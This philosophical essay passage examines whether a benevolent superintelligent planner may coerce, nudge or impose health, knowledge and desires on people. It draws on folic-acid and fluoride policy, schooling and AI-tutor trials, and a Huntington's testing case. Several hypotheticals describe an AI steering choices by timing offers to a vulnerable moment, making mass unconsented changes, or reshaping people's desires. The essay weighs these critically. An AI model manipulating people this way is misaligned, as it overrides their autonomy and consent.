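Interference may still be wrong, and *Coercion* distinguishes this from its being bad for the person coerced. But an agent that aims only at wellbeing counts only what is bad for people. Suppose a regular visitor to a casino loses 2 points of wellbeing if a flood destroys it, and 2.1 if the state shuts it. If staying away is worth 3 points to him, closing it by force leaves him 0.9 points better off. On these figures, being forced adds only 0.1 to his loss, and it would have to matter far more to justify a general ban on coercion.

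By the same reasoning, the agent cannot protect people's autonomy just by not interfering. If a loss caused by bad luck is nearly as bad as the same loss caused by interference, an agent that cares about autonomy has almost as much reason to pull the man out of the pit as not to push him in.

But Wall's low estimate for governments may not apply to a superintelligence. One that advised people every day and ran their workplaces would be more like an employer than a distant ministry. If it interfered without justification, people might feel the effects in everything else they did. It could reduce the damage by following published rules because, as Wall says of the law, people can plan around restrictions they can predict.

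### A planner who coerces no one

Suppose a planner never threatens or lies to anyone, but decides which jobs and homes are available to each person. It believes Lena would be better off in medical research. She can still afford her pottery studio, and she could also take a place in law or nursing. The planner makes sure she hears about a research job just after a bad week's sales, because it knows she will accept it then. She takes the job and enjoys the work.

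Lena has the mental abilities Raz requires and plenty of good options, and nobody has coerced her. Whether she is independent depends on what counts as manipulation, which Raz describes only briefly, as subjecting one person's will to another's. Her will does seem subject to the planner's, because the planner got her to choose what it had picked for her. But a planner with this much power can't avoid influencing her. Even doing nothing would have meant leaving her in pottery when it could have acted. Raz therefore can't require that nobody design her options.

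Colburn's account of responsibility suggests asking what would have happened if Lena had refused. If the planner would have kept improving its offers until she gave in, she would have ended up in research whatever she first decided, so she is not responsible for being there. If it would have let her go back to her wheel, the outcome depended on her. A planner that designs options can therefore leave people some responsibility for their lives by accepting their refusals.

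Enoch would probably still object to the planner telling Lena about the job on a wet Monday. He describes a man who waits until after a good dinner to discuss holidays, because his partner gives in more easily then. One such evening may not matter much, but if the couple settled nearly everything this way, the man would not be respecting her autonomy. The planner could avoid the problem by telling Lena about the job on an ordinary day and explaining why it recommends it.

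Raz's pluralism about value protects Lena in another way. He thinks many good lives can't be ranked against each other. If pottery and research are like this, the planner has no reason to steer her towards either, and she can settle the question by choosing. For Wall, choosing between such options is one way people make their lives their own. But Raz's pluralism protects her only while neither life is better for her. When her pottery is failing and she is lonely and often ill, research is probably better, and Raz would let the planner subsidize it and argue for it. He would still see closing her studio to push her out as a serious loss, because pottery is worthwhile and she has built her life around it. If she had spent those years on something worthless, such as splitting pebbles, his theory would give the planner no reason to keep the beach open.

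## May health be imposed on people?

Lena can turn down a better job that a planner offers her, but she may never notice if it improves her bread or tap water. Health is the easiest good to provide without people noticing. Governments and food companies have added vitamins and minerals to food and water for about a century, so we can look at real results as well as thought experiments.

### Is health good in itself?

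List theorists disagree about whether health is a component of wellbeing or only a means to other components. Reichlin includes health on his list, while Fletcher does not. Hooker's method of comparing two lives seems to favour Fletcher. Suppose Ada and Beth both live to ninety, free of pain and equally happy in their work and friendships. Beth was born with one kidney, but it never causes her trouble and nobody finds out. Ada had the healthier body, yet it is hard to see how her life went better. Reichlin appeals to how people feel about health once they lose it. But they usually lose other things at the same time, such as sleep, work or the ability to climb their own stairs, and those losses explain the regret just as well.

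How far a planner should go in imposing health depends partly on whether health is good in itself or only as a means. Suppose a ballet dancer is ruining her feet. If health is good in itself, any improvement in it benefits her a little, so the planner has a reason to stop her whatever her plans are. If health is a means, its value depends on what she would use it for, and for the next ten years she would mostly use better feet to dance. The planner should still consider how she will walk at sixty, but it then has less reason to press health on an adult who is sacrificing it for something worthwhile.

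The two views have nearly the same implications for babies, since almost any project a child later takes up will be easier with a healthy brain and spine.

### Folic acid in British flour

Britain's newest measure of this kind protects embryos in the first weeks of pregnancy. From 13 December 2026, *The Bread and Flour (Amendment) (England) Regulations 2024* require millers to add folic acid to non-wholemeal common wheat flour. The Real Bread Campaign says millers in the rest of the UK have the same deadline. It calls the nutrients that millers already have to add "token". Some fortified products were due in shops from autumn 2025, and shops may sell off older stock after the deadline.

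Folic acid is the synthetic form of folate, a B vitamin that cells need to make DNA. An embryo's brain and spinal cord develop from a tube that closes about four weeks after conception, often before the woman knows she is pregnant. If she has too little folate, the tube is more likely to stay partly open. The resulting neural tube defects include spina bifida, which damages the spinal cord, and anencephaly, in which much of the brain is missing and the baby cannot survive. In a 1991 trial by Britain's Medical Research Council, folic acid prevented 72% of recurrences among women who had already had an affected pregnancy.

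Women can get this protection from folic acid tablets, and the government advises them to take 400 micrograms a day from before conception until the twelfth week of pregnancy. But about half of British pregnancies are unplanned (Food Standards Agency, *Explanatory Memorandum to The Bread and Flour (Wales) Regulations 2025*, 2025), so the advice often comes too late. Jonathan Bestwick and colleagues studied nearly half a million pregnant women in England and found that the share who had taken folic acid before pregnancy fell from 35% around 2000 to 31% in 2011–12. Among teenagers it was about 6%. *A forgotten supplement* (Marshall, 2026) describes a continuing decline.

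Fortified flour reaches women who never planned to take a supplement. According to the government's guidance, *Folic acid*, 99% of households buy bread and 76% of people eat white bread. Neural tube defects affect about 1,000 British pregnancies a year, and the Food Standards Agency expects, based on modelling, that the rule will prevent 150 to 220 of them (15–22%). In Canada, recorded neural tube defects fell by 46% after fortification became compulsory in 1998, though other changes may have contributed.

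The British dose is 250 micrograms per 100 grams of flour. A woman would have to eat 160 grams of flour a day, roughly a third of a large loaf, to get as much as a tablet contains, so the guidance for women is still to take the tablets.

Anyone who objects to added folic acid can check for it in the ingredients list, where it must appear, and buy wholemeal bread or products made from spelt or gluten-free flour instead. Very small mills are also exempt. The wholemeal exemption makes the rule easy to avoid, but it also leaves a woman unprotected if she eats only wholemeal bread and doesn't take folic acid tablets.

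### Who benefits from the flour?

On Gerald Dworkin's definition, an act is paternalistic only if its sole reason is the good of the person it interferes with. A seventy-year-old man who has toast every morning will swallow folic acid for years, but mainly for the sake of other people's children. The guidance also mentions that folate helps everyone form healthy red blood cells, so the rule is somewhat paternalistic towards him. It is more so towards a woman who wants a healthy baby and has not taken folic acid tablets. But for most people who eat the bread, the rule mainly serves others, like a tax that pays for schools.

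Joan Morris and colleagues found that 81% of affected British pregnancies between 1991 and 2012 ended in termination. If that share still holds for the 200 or so pregnancies that fortified flour would protect each year, the rule will prevent about 160 terminations and about 40 births of children with these conditions. In those 160 cases, couples keep a pregnancy they may have badly wanted. Their children benefit too only if a person can benefit from being born, which philosophers dispute.

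In 2021 a High Court judge ruled in favour of Evie Toombes, who was born with a neural tube defect in November 2001. Her mother had seen a doctor in February 2001 about trying for a baby. The judge accepted that, with correct advice about folic acid, her mother would have waited before conceiving and would have had a healthy child. But a later conception would have involved a different egg and sperm, so the healthy child would have been somebody else. Parfit made this puzzle famous as the non-identity problem. Fortified flour mostly avoids the problem, because a woman who eats it conceives when she would have anyway, and the same embryo gets more folate.

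### Fluoride in tap water

Adding fluoride, a mineral that strengthens teeth, to drinking water is harder to defend than fortifying flour, because the benefit is now smaller and the water is harder to avoid. More than 200 million Americans, almost two-thirds of the population, drink fluoridated water, according to Fortune (2025).

Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, examined 157 studies comparing places with and without fluoride added to their water. Its *Water fluoridation less effective now than in past* reports that the benefit has shrunk since the 1970s, when fluoride toothpaste became common. In recent studies, fluoridation prevented decay in about a quarter of a baby tooth per child on average, according to ABC 17 News. Children may not benefit equally, since the average would be the same if one child in four kept a whole tooth healthy and the other three gained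 nothing.

Choi and Simon (2025), in *Projected Outcomes of Removing Fluoride From US Public Water Systems*, estimated that ending fluoridation across the country would raise tooth decay among children by 7.5 percentage points and cost $9.8 billion over five years. After Calgary, Canada, stopped fluoridating its water in 2011, children's teeth got worse and their IQ scores did not improve, according to Kumar, Moss and colleagues in *Fluoride and Neurodevelopmental Hazard Modelling*.

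Some studies link fluoride to lower IQ, but most of the evidence concerns doses far above the 0.7 milligrams per litre that American authorities recommend. *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water* reports that, at 0.7 to 1.4 milligrams per litre, two reliable studies that followed children over time found an association and two did not. The apparent loss was one to four IQ points, and other differences between the families might explain it.

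*Municipal water fluoridation, adolescent IQ, and cognition across the life course* (Warren, Rumore and colleagues, 2026) looked at 10,317 people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. Those who grew up with fluoridated water did no worse on IQ tests at sixteen, or on cognitive tests up to the age of eighty. The researchers inferred exposure from where people lived and could not measure how much fluoride anyone swallowed. Scientists still disagree, and *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children’s IQ* defends the studies that found harm. Harm at the recommended level looks unlikely on present evidence. But saving a quarter of a tooth would not be worth losing even one IQ point, so the case for fluoridation depends on it not lowering IQ.

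American states disagree about whether to fluoridate water. Utah banned fluoridation in March 2025 and Florida followed in May, and CareQuest Institute (2026) reports that other states were considering similar bills in 2026. By contrast, ADA News' *Connecticut bill defends community water fluoridation* describes how Connecticut wrote the 0.7-milligram level into state law. Some local suppliers are stopping on their own. *Davie County ends water fluoridation after supply chain problems* (Blythe, 2026) reports that officials in that North Carolina county cited individual choice as well as supply problems.

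In May 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that would have made the Environmental Protection Agency regulate fluoridation. The court did not decide whether the recommended level is dangerous, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. In August, according to EPA's *Fluoride in Drinking Water*, the agency published its plan for assessing fluoride's toxicity. A draft assessment is to follow.

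Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called fluoridation "basically forced medication", according to WLRN's *Gov. Ron DeSantis signs measure banning fluoride in Florida tap water* (2025). He has a point that it is hard to avoid. People who dislike fluoridated water have to buy bottled water or a special filter, whereas those who dislike fortified flour can just pick a different loaf. Utah's law lets pharmacists prescribe fluoride, according to MultiState (2025), so people there can choose to take it. This works well for adults, but a five-year-old whose parents never get round to it gets toothache without having chosen anything. A statewide ban also takes a choice away from towns that want to fluoridate.

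### Salt, seat belts and vaccines

Iodized salt has probably done more good than either. A fetus that gets too little iodine may suffer lasting brain damage. American companies began selling iodized salt in 1924, and James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil used military records to compare people born before and after that date in places with more or less natural iodine. They estimated that iodized salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. They also found a rise in deaths from thyroid disease, mostly among older people whose bodies had adapted to little iodine. Iodized salt thus helped the young but harmed some older people, which is a reason for care even with a measure this mild. No American law made anyone buy it, and plain salt stayed on sale, though many other countries now require iodization.

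Seat-belt laws are the clearest case of paternalism here, because they mainly benefit the person who has to buckle up. American safety officials estimate that a belt cuts a front-seat car passenger's risk of death by about 45%. When Britain made front-seat belts compulsory in 1983, use rose from about 40% to over 90%. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav estimated that raising American belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year. This was fewer than the government had predicted, but they found no good evidence that wearing a belt makes people drive more dangerously.

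Vaccine mandates are more intrusive because they require an injection, but they are justified largely by the protection of other people. Two doses of measles vaccine prevent about 97% of cases among people exposed to the virus, and outbreaks don't spread easily where nearly everyone has had both doses. In 2016 California ended exemptions from school vaccination requirements based on parents' beliefs. Ndifreke Nyathi and colleagues estimated that this raised measles vaccination by 3.3 percentage points, although medical exemptions also rose slightly. Parents who still refused could teach their children at home. The best-known American precedent for compelling adults also involved a fairly mild penalty, a five-dollar fine that the Supreme Court upheld in 1905 against a man who refused smallpox vaccination during an epidemic.

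| Measure | Effect | Who benefits most | How to avoid it | Self-direction lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folic acid in flour | 15–22% fewer neural tube defects expected | future children and their parents | buy wholemeal or spelt | almost none |
| Fluoridated water | decay in about a quarter of a baby tooth less per child | children | buy bottled water or a filter | little, but hard to escape at home |
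| Iodized salt | about 15 IQ points where iodine was scarcest | children, through their mothers | buy plain salt, where shops sell it | almost none |
| Seat-belt law | belts cut front-seat deaths by about 45% | the wearer | break the law and risk a fine | one small choice on every trip |
| School vaccine mandate | measles vaccination up 3.3 points in California | the child and the people around her | medical exemption or home schooling | a parent's decision about a child's body |

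The health measures that interfere least with people's lives also do much of the good. This is partly luck, because iodine and folic acid are cheap, tasteless and effective in tiny amounts.

### The intervention ladder

In its 2007 report *Public Health: Ethical Issues*, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, ranked such measures on an eight-rung "intervention ladder". On the lowest rung, the state does nothing or only monitors the situation. On the higher rungs, in order, it informs people, makes healthy choices possible, changes the default, offers incentives, imposes disincentives, restricts choice and eliminates choice. The higher the rung, the stronger the justification a government needs.

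Angus Dawson objected in 2016 that the ladder assumes, without argument, that liberty has priority. A government deciding what to do about children's teeth might care just as much about fairness between rich and poor, which the ladder leaves out. A year earlier, P. E. Griffiths and C. West had complained that the ladder ranks doing nothing as the best option for autonomy. They proposed a version on which some measures score above zero because they make people more autonomous. Providing iodine is an example, since a child who is spared brain damage can run more of her own life.

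The ladder also ranks measures by method, which is a poor guide to how much they intrude. A seat-belt law sits near the top because it leaves no legal choice. An insurer's discount for customers who wear a watch that records every step and every hour of sleep sits several rungs lower because it is only an incentive, yet many people would rather wear a seat belt than the watch.

Besides using the ladder, the Council said that the state should not try to coerce adults into leading healthy lives, and that measures without individual consent need a mandate from a fair procedure such as a democratic vote. It therefore left fluoridation to local decisions.

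### Conly's case for coercion

Sarah Conly argues against the Council's first restriction in *Against Autonomy* (2013). Decades of psychological research show that people discount the future, underestimate their own risks and stick with whatever they are doing, so they often fail to get what they want. We stop a friend from boarding the wrong train, and Conly thinks the state should treat smoking in much the same way, by banning cigarettes. She prefers open bans to nudges, which she considers manipulative and often too weak.

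Conly wants to help people reach their own long-term goals without imposing goals on them, so she isn't an objective-list theorist. She accepts a ban only if it targets something that conflicts with those goals, it works, it does more good than harm, and no less burdensome method would work as well. An objective-list theorist could go further and stop a smoker who has thought it over and would rather have the cigarettes than the extra years.

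One objection is that people's goals differ. About two-thirds of American smokers say in surveys that they want to quit, but the other third don't say so. Conly accepts that laws are blunt and will frustrate some people who would have chosen differently. Critics also point out that officials have the same biases as everyone else and are lobbied too. Conly can answer that a committee with time to deliberate about other people's cigarettes is in a better position to decide than a smoker who wants one now. Bans can also fail in practice. Bhutan prohibited the sale of tobacco in 2004, but smugglers continued to supply it, and the government eventually lifted the ban.

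Conly answers the charge of disrespect much as perfectionists do, by saying that it isn't insulting to assume people have the biases psychologists find in everyone. This does little to answer a smoker who thinks she had a right to make the decision herself, even if she made it badly.

A superintelligence could avoid the officials' biases and tell which smokers want to stop. This seems to strengthen Conly's case, but knowing who wants to stop also makes force much less necessary. The superintelligence could offer the two-thirds who want to quit a lock on their own cigarette purchases, to switch on when they feel determined. Those who used it would be binding themselves, and Conly's argument doesn't cover smokers who don't want to quit. The remaining case for coercion would concern people who want to quit but turn down every offer of help, and there are surely some.

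### Compulsory diet, exercise and sobriety

The record supports a limited permission to impose health. The best measures burden people very little. They are also public, so anyone who reads the label can find the folic acid. People can reverse them. Calgary stopped fluoridation, but after seeing the results its residents voted in 2021 to bring it back, and the city resumed it in 2025. Citizens can also argue with the authorities that make the decision. The British governments held a consultation before changing the flour rules and received 369 responses. Adding the folic acid secretly would have prevented just as many defects, but nobody could have chosen to avoid it or voted against it.

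Removing a harmful ingredient is similar to these precedents. Eric Brandt and colleagues found that hospital admissions for heart attacks and strokes fell 6.2% further in New York counties that restricted trans fats in restaurants than in counties that did not. People in those counties could still order doughnuts, whereas a compulsory diet would determine what they ate several times a day, including at weddings and religious festivals, and somebody would have to watch them eat. Such a diet might save far more lives than folic acid does. An agent that only weighed autonomy against other goods, as in the sums about Omar's seat belt, might therefore impose one on a man whose eating was about to kill him, but it could not cite fortified flour as a precedent.

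Compulsory exercise would work, as it does with army recruits. It might even add more time to people's lives than it takes up. Steven Moore and colleagues found that people who did the recommended amount, roughly 150 minutes of brisk walking a week, lived about 3.4 years longer than inactive people. Fifty years of such walks take up a little over one year of waking life. Healthier people find exercise easier, so the true gain may be smaller. It is still a good reason to exercise, but a weaker reason to force someone else to. If health is a means, what matters is what people do with their time, and compulsory exercise would take two and a half hours of it every week.

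The United States tried to impose sobriety on everyone from 1920 to 1933. Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level and then recovered to 60–70%. Meanwhile, criminals took over the trade. South Dakota has done better with a narrower policy, which makes many people arrested for drunk driving take a breath test twice a day and sends them to jail for a day or two if they fail. Beau Kilmer and colleagues found that this cut repeat drunk-driving arrests by 12% and domestic violence arrests by 9%. The programme is coercive and intrusive, but it applies to people who have already endangered others, so it doesn't show that the state may keep a drinker who endangers no one else sober for his own good.

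A superintelligence might not need these heavy measures, because it could find many more small ones. A British advisory committee first recommended adding folic acid to flour in 2006, twenty years before the requirement takes effect. An AI that found one comparable improvement an hour would have about 175,000 proposals in that time. Few would be worth objecting to individually, but together they could determine much of what people eat and breathe. There would be too many to hold a consultation on each. Voters might instead approve a general rule, such as one letting the AI change ingredients if it labels the changes and keeps an unaltered version on sale at the same price. They would then have consented to the rule, but hardly to each change made under it.

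## May knowledge be imposed on people?

An AI that changes the ingredients of bread can list every change on the label, but a shopper learns about the changes only if she reads it. Most objective lists of what makes a life go well include knowledge, so an AI planner that accepted one would have reason to increase her knowledge of this and other subjects. How far it could impose knowledge on her depends on the kind of knowledge.

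### Information and understanding

Information is knowledge that something is so, while understanding is knowledge of how or why it is so. Someone who understands something can answer new questions about it. Suppose a teacher tells Priya that summer comes because the Earth's axis is tilted. She believes him and can repeat it a year later, but when he asks why Australians have summer in December, she guesses that Australia is nearer the Sun. She has the information without understanding the seasons. Plenty of adults also lack this kind of understanding. In the film *A Private Universe* (1987), 23 Harvard students, graduates and staff were asked to explain either the seasons or the phases of the moon, and 21 got it wrong.

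Information is close to something one person can simply give another, since Priya only had to hear her teacher and trust him. To understand the seasons, though, she must picture a tilted ball going round a lamp and see which half gets more light. Her teacher can bring the ball and the lamp, but she has to do the picturing herself.

A superintelligence might one day rearrange Priya's brain overnight so that she woke up understanding the seasons. If understanding is just the ability to answer new questions, she would have it without doing anything, but she would miss the achievement of working it out. With existing methods, she has to do the thinking herself, and force can at most make her sit down and try, as schools have long done with children.

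### What compulsory schooling achieves

Raising the school-leaving age creates something close to an experiment, because pupils born just before the cut-off may leave while those born just after it have to stay. When Britain raised the age from 14 to 15 in 1947, the share of pupils leaving at 14 fell from 57% to under 10% within two years (Oreopoulos 2006, *Estimating Average and Local Average Treatment Effects of Education*). Oreopoulos compared the pupils on either side of such changes in Britain, Northern Ireland and North America, and estimated that an extra compulsory year raised adult earnings by 10–14%.

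Nearly all the British pupils who would have left at 14 now left at 15. Proast hoped that moderate force would make people take an interest in what they had ignored, but the extra year interested few pupils enough to make them stay for another. In the schools' defence, most of these pupils were in places where people expected them to leave as soon as they could.

Other economists soon doubted the earnings figure. Paul Devereux and Robert Hart reanalysed the same British survey in *Forced to be Rich?* and found an average gain of about 3%, with 4–7% for men and nothing for women. Using better earnings records, they found 3–4% for men and again nothing for women. Damon Clark, in *The Quality of Lower-Track Education*, used new data and found almost no effect on the earnings of either sex. Over 95% of the pupils the law kept at school were in the lower track, since the academic schools were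 reserved for the top fifth.

The disagreement extends beyond Britain. Clark and Nielsen (2026), in *The Returns to Education*, collected 79 estimates, mostly from changes in leaving ages, which averaged a gain of 8.2% per year of schooling. Because the less precise studies reported larger gains and suspiciously few reported losses, they concluded that researchers and journals had left disappointing results unpublished, and that the true gain is between 0% and 3%. Crawfurd (2026), in *The Returns to Education: A Comment*, applied the standard corrections for unpublished results to the same data, and most of them gave 5–6%. The near-zero figure depends on assuming that a great many studies with negative results are missing, and Crawfurd found little sign of them. His estimate looks better supported, but results vary so much between countries and reforms that no average is much help in predicting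 what the next reform would do.

Earnings are also a poor measure of knowledge. According to IZA World of Labor's *How effective is compulsory schooling as a policy instrument?*, earnings rise most when a reform keeps pupils in school until they gain an important qualification, so employers may be paying partly for the certificate. Test scores are more direct evidence. Between 1955 and 1972 Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different districts. According to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, researchers compared the districts using the military entrance examination scores of over 100,000 men and estimated that each extra year added 3.7 IQ points. A later meta-analysis, summarized in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, estimated the gain from another year of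 basic schooling at about two points.

IQ tests ask people to solve unfamiliar problems, so these gains are unlikely to consist only of facts that teachers presented. Some of the pupils whom the law kept in class must also have done some thinking there.

### AI tutors

AI systems let researchers test more directly whether understanding depends on the learner's own work, because the same program can explain a problem to a student or solve it for her. In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the evidence and found, among 1,686 papers, 52 studies that could show cause and effect. Students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand new material than when they used it to produce their work, although neither use helped consistently.

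In one small Canadian experiment in the review, beginners who had ChatGPT write a complete program did well on the task but showed little understanding of the program. In a much larger trial in Turkey, high-school students used GPT-4 for mathematics practice. Bailey (2026), in *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*, reports that they did much better on the practice problems, but scored 17% worse than other students once they no longer had the AI. A version that gave step-by-step hints largely avoided this harm.

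Tutors needn't always withhold answers. In another experiment in the Stanford review, a chatbot gave feedback to 199 American college students. Those who got the answer and an explanation at once scored higher afterwards than those who first got encouragement and hints. A learner can still do her own thinking about an answer someone else gives her.

Two larger trials show how much depends on what students do with a tutor. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. The researchers randomly chose half the classes in each school and grade, and asked their teachers to use Gemini's tutoring mode in half their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the goals and wrote opening questions, students worked with the AI in pairs, and the class then discussed what it had learned. Compared with ordinary lessons, this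 raised scores by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Students mainly sought a direct answer in only 5% of conversations.

That gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49, and the trial can't show how much of it came from the AI rather than the pair work and discussion that accompanied it. Google ran the trial on its own product, although an outside company wrote and marked the tests. Students who were already good at mathematics gained most. Each standard deviation of prior skill added 0.195 to the effect, so if that pattern holds across the whole range of skill, students well below average gained almost nothing.

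The Tennessee trial was longer and its gains were smaller. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly assigned grades within 18 middle schools to practise on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Students practised in daily remedial mathematics sessions they had to attend. Over two school years, assignment to the program raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, and the estimated gain from a full year of active participation was 0.14. Practising on the same website without the AI seems to raise scores about as much.

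The students barely used the tutor. The median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days, and wrote to it in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The school could make students attend and give them easy access to a tutor, but asking for help when confused "remained a choice", as Oreopoulos and Low put it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way".

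A planner could put more pressure on students. In a smaller experiment in the same district, described in the Stanford review, an AI tutor clearly improved performance on practised material only when the software required students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Students could not advance without doing the work. But the requirement did not clearly improve performance on a later test, so some of what they worked out under pressure may not have lasted.

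### Why children and not adults?

Few people object to making a seven-year-old learn to read, but most would object to forcing a forty-year-old back to school. One reason is that a seven-year-old has less autonomy to lose. She has hardly thought about what she values, and if the state didn't decide how she spent her mornings, her parents would. She also can't judge what reading is worth until she can do it, and she has perhaps eighty years to use it.

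Like a child, a woman who has never learned to read doesn't fully know what she is missing. In December 1919 the Soviet government ordered all illiterate people aged 8 to 50 to learn to read. It gave workers two hours a day off on full pay to study, and threatened to prosecute people who refused. Someone who learned at forty-five probably benefited enormously, since reading opens up so much else. But she could have asked people who read whether it was worth the trouble, and two paid hours a day might have persuaded her without any threat.

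On the additive model, the case for compelling a child to learn weakens gradually as she grows up and acquires projects that lessons would interrupt. An adult plumber may refuse a physics course from a Nobel laureate because he can already run his own life, and he can still do that if a superintelligence offers the course. So a superintelligence can't justify treating everyone as a pupil just because everyone is ignorant compared with it. This argument works for a planner that gives adults a right to refuse once they reach some level of competence, but a planner that only adds up goods has to consider how much good the physics would do him.

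### Being able to and having to

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's approach to justice seems to protect the plumber. It distinguishes capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be something, from functionings, which are the actual doings and beings. It asks governments to secure capabilities and leave people free not to use them. On this view, a government should make sure everyone can eat, but someone with plenty of food may fast. It should likewise make sure everyone can learn physics, but let the plumber watch football instead.

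Claassen (2014), in *Capability Paternalism*, doubts that the state can limit itself to promoting capabilities. Nussbaum allows exceptions in which it promotes the functioning itself, and from her remarks Claassen derives five categories of exception that a capability theory can hardly avoid. The obvious one is childhood, because nobody can read at twenty without having read earlier. A state that wants adults to be able to read therefore has to make children read. Claassen argues that some of the categories tend to expand so far that promoting functionings could become the norm.

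This could happen with skills that fade with disuse. Suppose Greta lets an AI read everything for her for fifteen years and can no longer follow her tenancy agreement. If the state owes her the capability to understand a contract, it may have to make her practise, as it did when she was seven. Whether it must depends on three things that Claassen thinks would limit the expansion: how high a level of each capability the state has to guarantee, how many capabilities are on its list, and whether people who choose to let a capability lapse are responsible for losing it. A short list would limit it a good deal, and Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism* says that Claassen's later book builds the theory around a single central capability, navigational agency, which is roughly the ability to find one's way among different ways of living. Greta could probably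 do that without reading contracts, as long as she could still question what the AI told her.

### Epistemic paternalism

Philosophers call it epistemic paternalism when someone interferes with how people inquire, without consulting them, to improve what they believe. For example, a judge may keep a defendant's old convictions from the jury because jurors would give them too much weight.

Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended interfering with people to improve their beliefs in *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013). People reason with predictable biases and are overconfident, so they tend not to use the remedies psychologists offer. A doctor who trusts her own judgement will ignore a statistical formula that predicts better than she does, and a hospital may have to require her to use it. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks such interference is justified when the evidence makes it very likely to improve the beliefs of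 those it affects, and when the reasons for improving their beliefs don't conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones.

In both examples, the interference mainly protects someone else, the defendant or the patient. Emma Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for Your Own Good* (2018), asks why better beliefs would justify interfering with a person for her own sake. If they are valuable because they improve her life, epistemic paternalism is ordinary paternalism and needs the same defence. If they are valuable for some other reason, it is hard to see why they would justify interference that does her no good. Nobody thinks, for example, that we may make someone memorize a telephone directory because it would give her thousands of true beliefs.

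A list theorist can accept the first answer, but she must then weigh knowledge against the other goods on her list, and knowing a single fact may count for very little. The difficult cases concern facts that are plainly important to someone who doesn't want to know them.

### The right not to know

Huntington's disease gradually destroys a person's control over movement, thought and mood, usually from middle age. Rosa is forty-two. Her father died of the disease, so she had an even chance of inheriting the faulty gene. If she has it and lives long enough, she will almost certainly fall ill. She could find out from a blood test, but after thinking about it for years she has declined. Most people in her position do the same, and in Britain fewer than one in five have taken the test.

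Suppose an AI that looks after Rosa's health works out the answer from the way she types, and could tell her in five seconds. Rosamond Rhodes has argued that people who value autonomy can't claim a right to this kind of ignorance, because nobody can plan her life well without the relevant facts. If she knew, Rosa might retire early, or see Peru while she can still walk. Roberto Andorno replies that choosing not to know is itself an exercise of autonomy. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine also supports this choice, requiring doctors to respect a patient's wish not to learn about her own health.

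Rhodes and Andorno are partly talking about different things. If autonomy is a good, the result might give Rosa more of it by letting her plan, or less by filling her remaining healthy years with thoughts of a future she had chosen not to think about. If she has sovereignty over her life, her refusal settles the matter. The evidence on distress doesn't show whether she should be told. Elisabeth Almqvist and colleagues surveyed testing centres around the world in 1999 and found that about 1% of 4,527 people had attempted or died by suicide, or been admitted to a psychiatric hospital, after the test. That is lower than many doctors had feared, but all those people had asked for their results, so the figure may not apply to someone who refused hers.

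Telling Rosa would also be irreversible, because nobody can make her forget, whereas a city can stop adding fluoride to its water. If the AI keeps quiet and she changes her mind, it can still tell her later. An agent that cares only about her wellbeing therefore has a strong reason to wait for her to ask, even if that reason gives her no right to refuse.

Other people may have a claim to the information. Rosa's son is twenty and wants to take the test before he has children. If he has inherited the gene through her, she must have it too, and she may guess his result from his expression. He isn't obliged to stay ignorant because she doesn't want to know, although he can try to keep the result from her. Letting him take the test is for his sake, so it isn't paternalism towards Rosa.

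The AI can also tell Rosa things that don't reveal her result. In 2025 the company uniQure reported that a gene therapy had slowed the disease in a small trial. If a treatment worked best before symptoms began, Rosa would need to know that it existed, because it would change what she was turning down by refusing to learn her result. The AI could tell everyone at risk about the treatment in the same words. Keeping the secret would be harder if the AI also managed her savings. If it advised her to spend more now because it knew she would fall ill, she might guess why. To respect her refusal, it would have to give her the advice it would give if it didn't know her result.

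## Can a benevolent power change what people want?

An AI that respects Rosa's refusal has to wait until she wants her test result. It could also try to make her want it, for instance by telling her every few weeks about somebody who felt relieved after taking the test. If this worked, Rosa would ask for the result herself and nobody would have overruled her, so an agent that can change desires may never need force. Philosophers have paid more attention to the reverse case, in which people in bad circumstances learn to want very little.

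### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes on a high trellis, can't reach them, and declares them too green to eat. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter that first appeared in 1983, treats the fox as the model of someone with an adaptive preference. If a farmer fences off the vine, a desire theorist has to say that the fox loses nothing, since he doesn't want the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't get them, so his lack of interest is a weak justification for the fence.

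In *Sour Grapes*, the book that contains the chapter, Elster raises a further problem. If the fox's desires adapted to anything, whatever we did to him would satisfy them. The goal of satisfying desires would then give us no basis for choosing how to treat him.

La Fontaine ends by asking whether the fox didn't do better than to complain, and perhaps he did if the grapes really were out of reach. Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately adjust their desires, which he calls character planning. A footballer who accepts at thirty-five that he will never play for his country, and takes up coaching instead, knows why his ambitions changed and can approve of the reason. The fox could hardly go on believing the grapes were sour if he realized he believed it because he couldn't reach them.

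Amartya Sen saw the same process in poverty. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns quotes his remark that someone hungry, ill and without shelter can still score highly for happiness or satisfied desires after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". Sen often cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which nearly half the widowers but only about one widow in forty described their health as poor or indifferent. The widows were probably no healthier. The survey covered health rather than desires, but a woman who doesn't think she is ill is unlikely to want a doctor.

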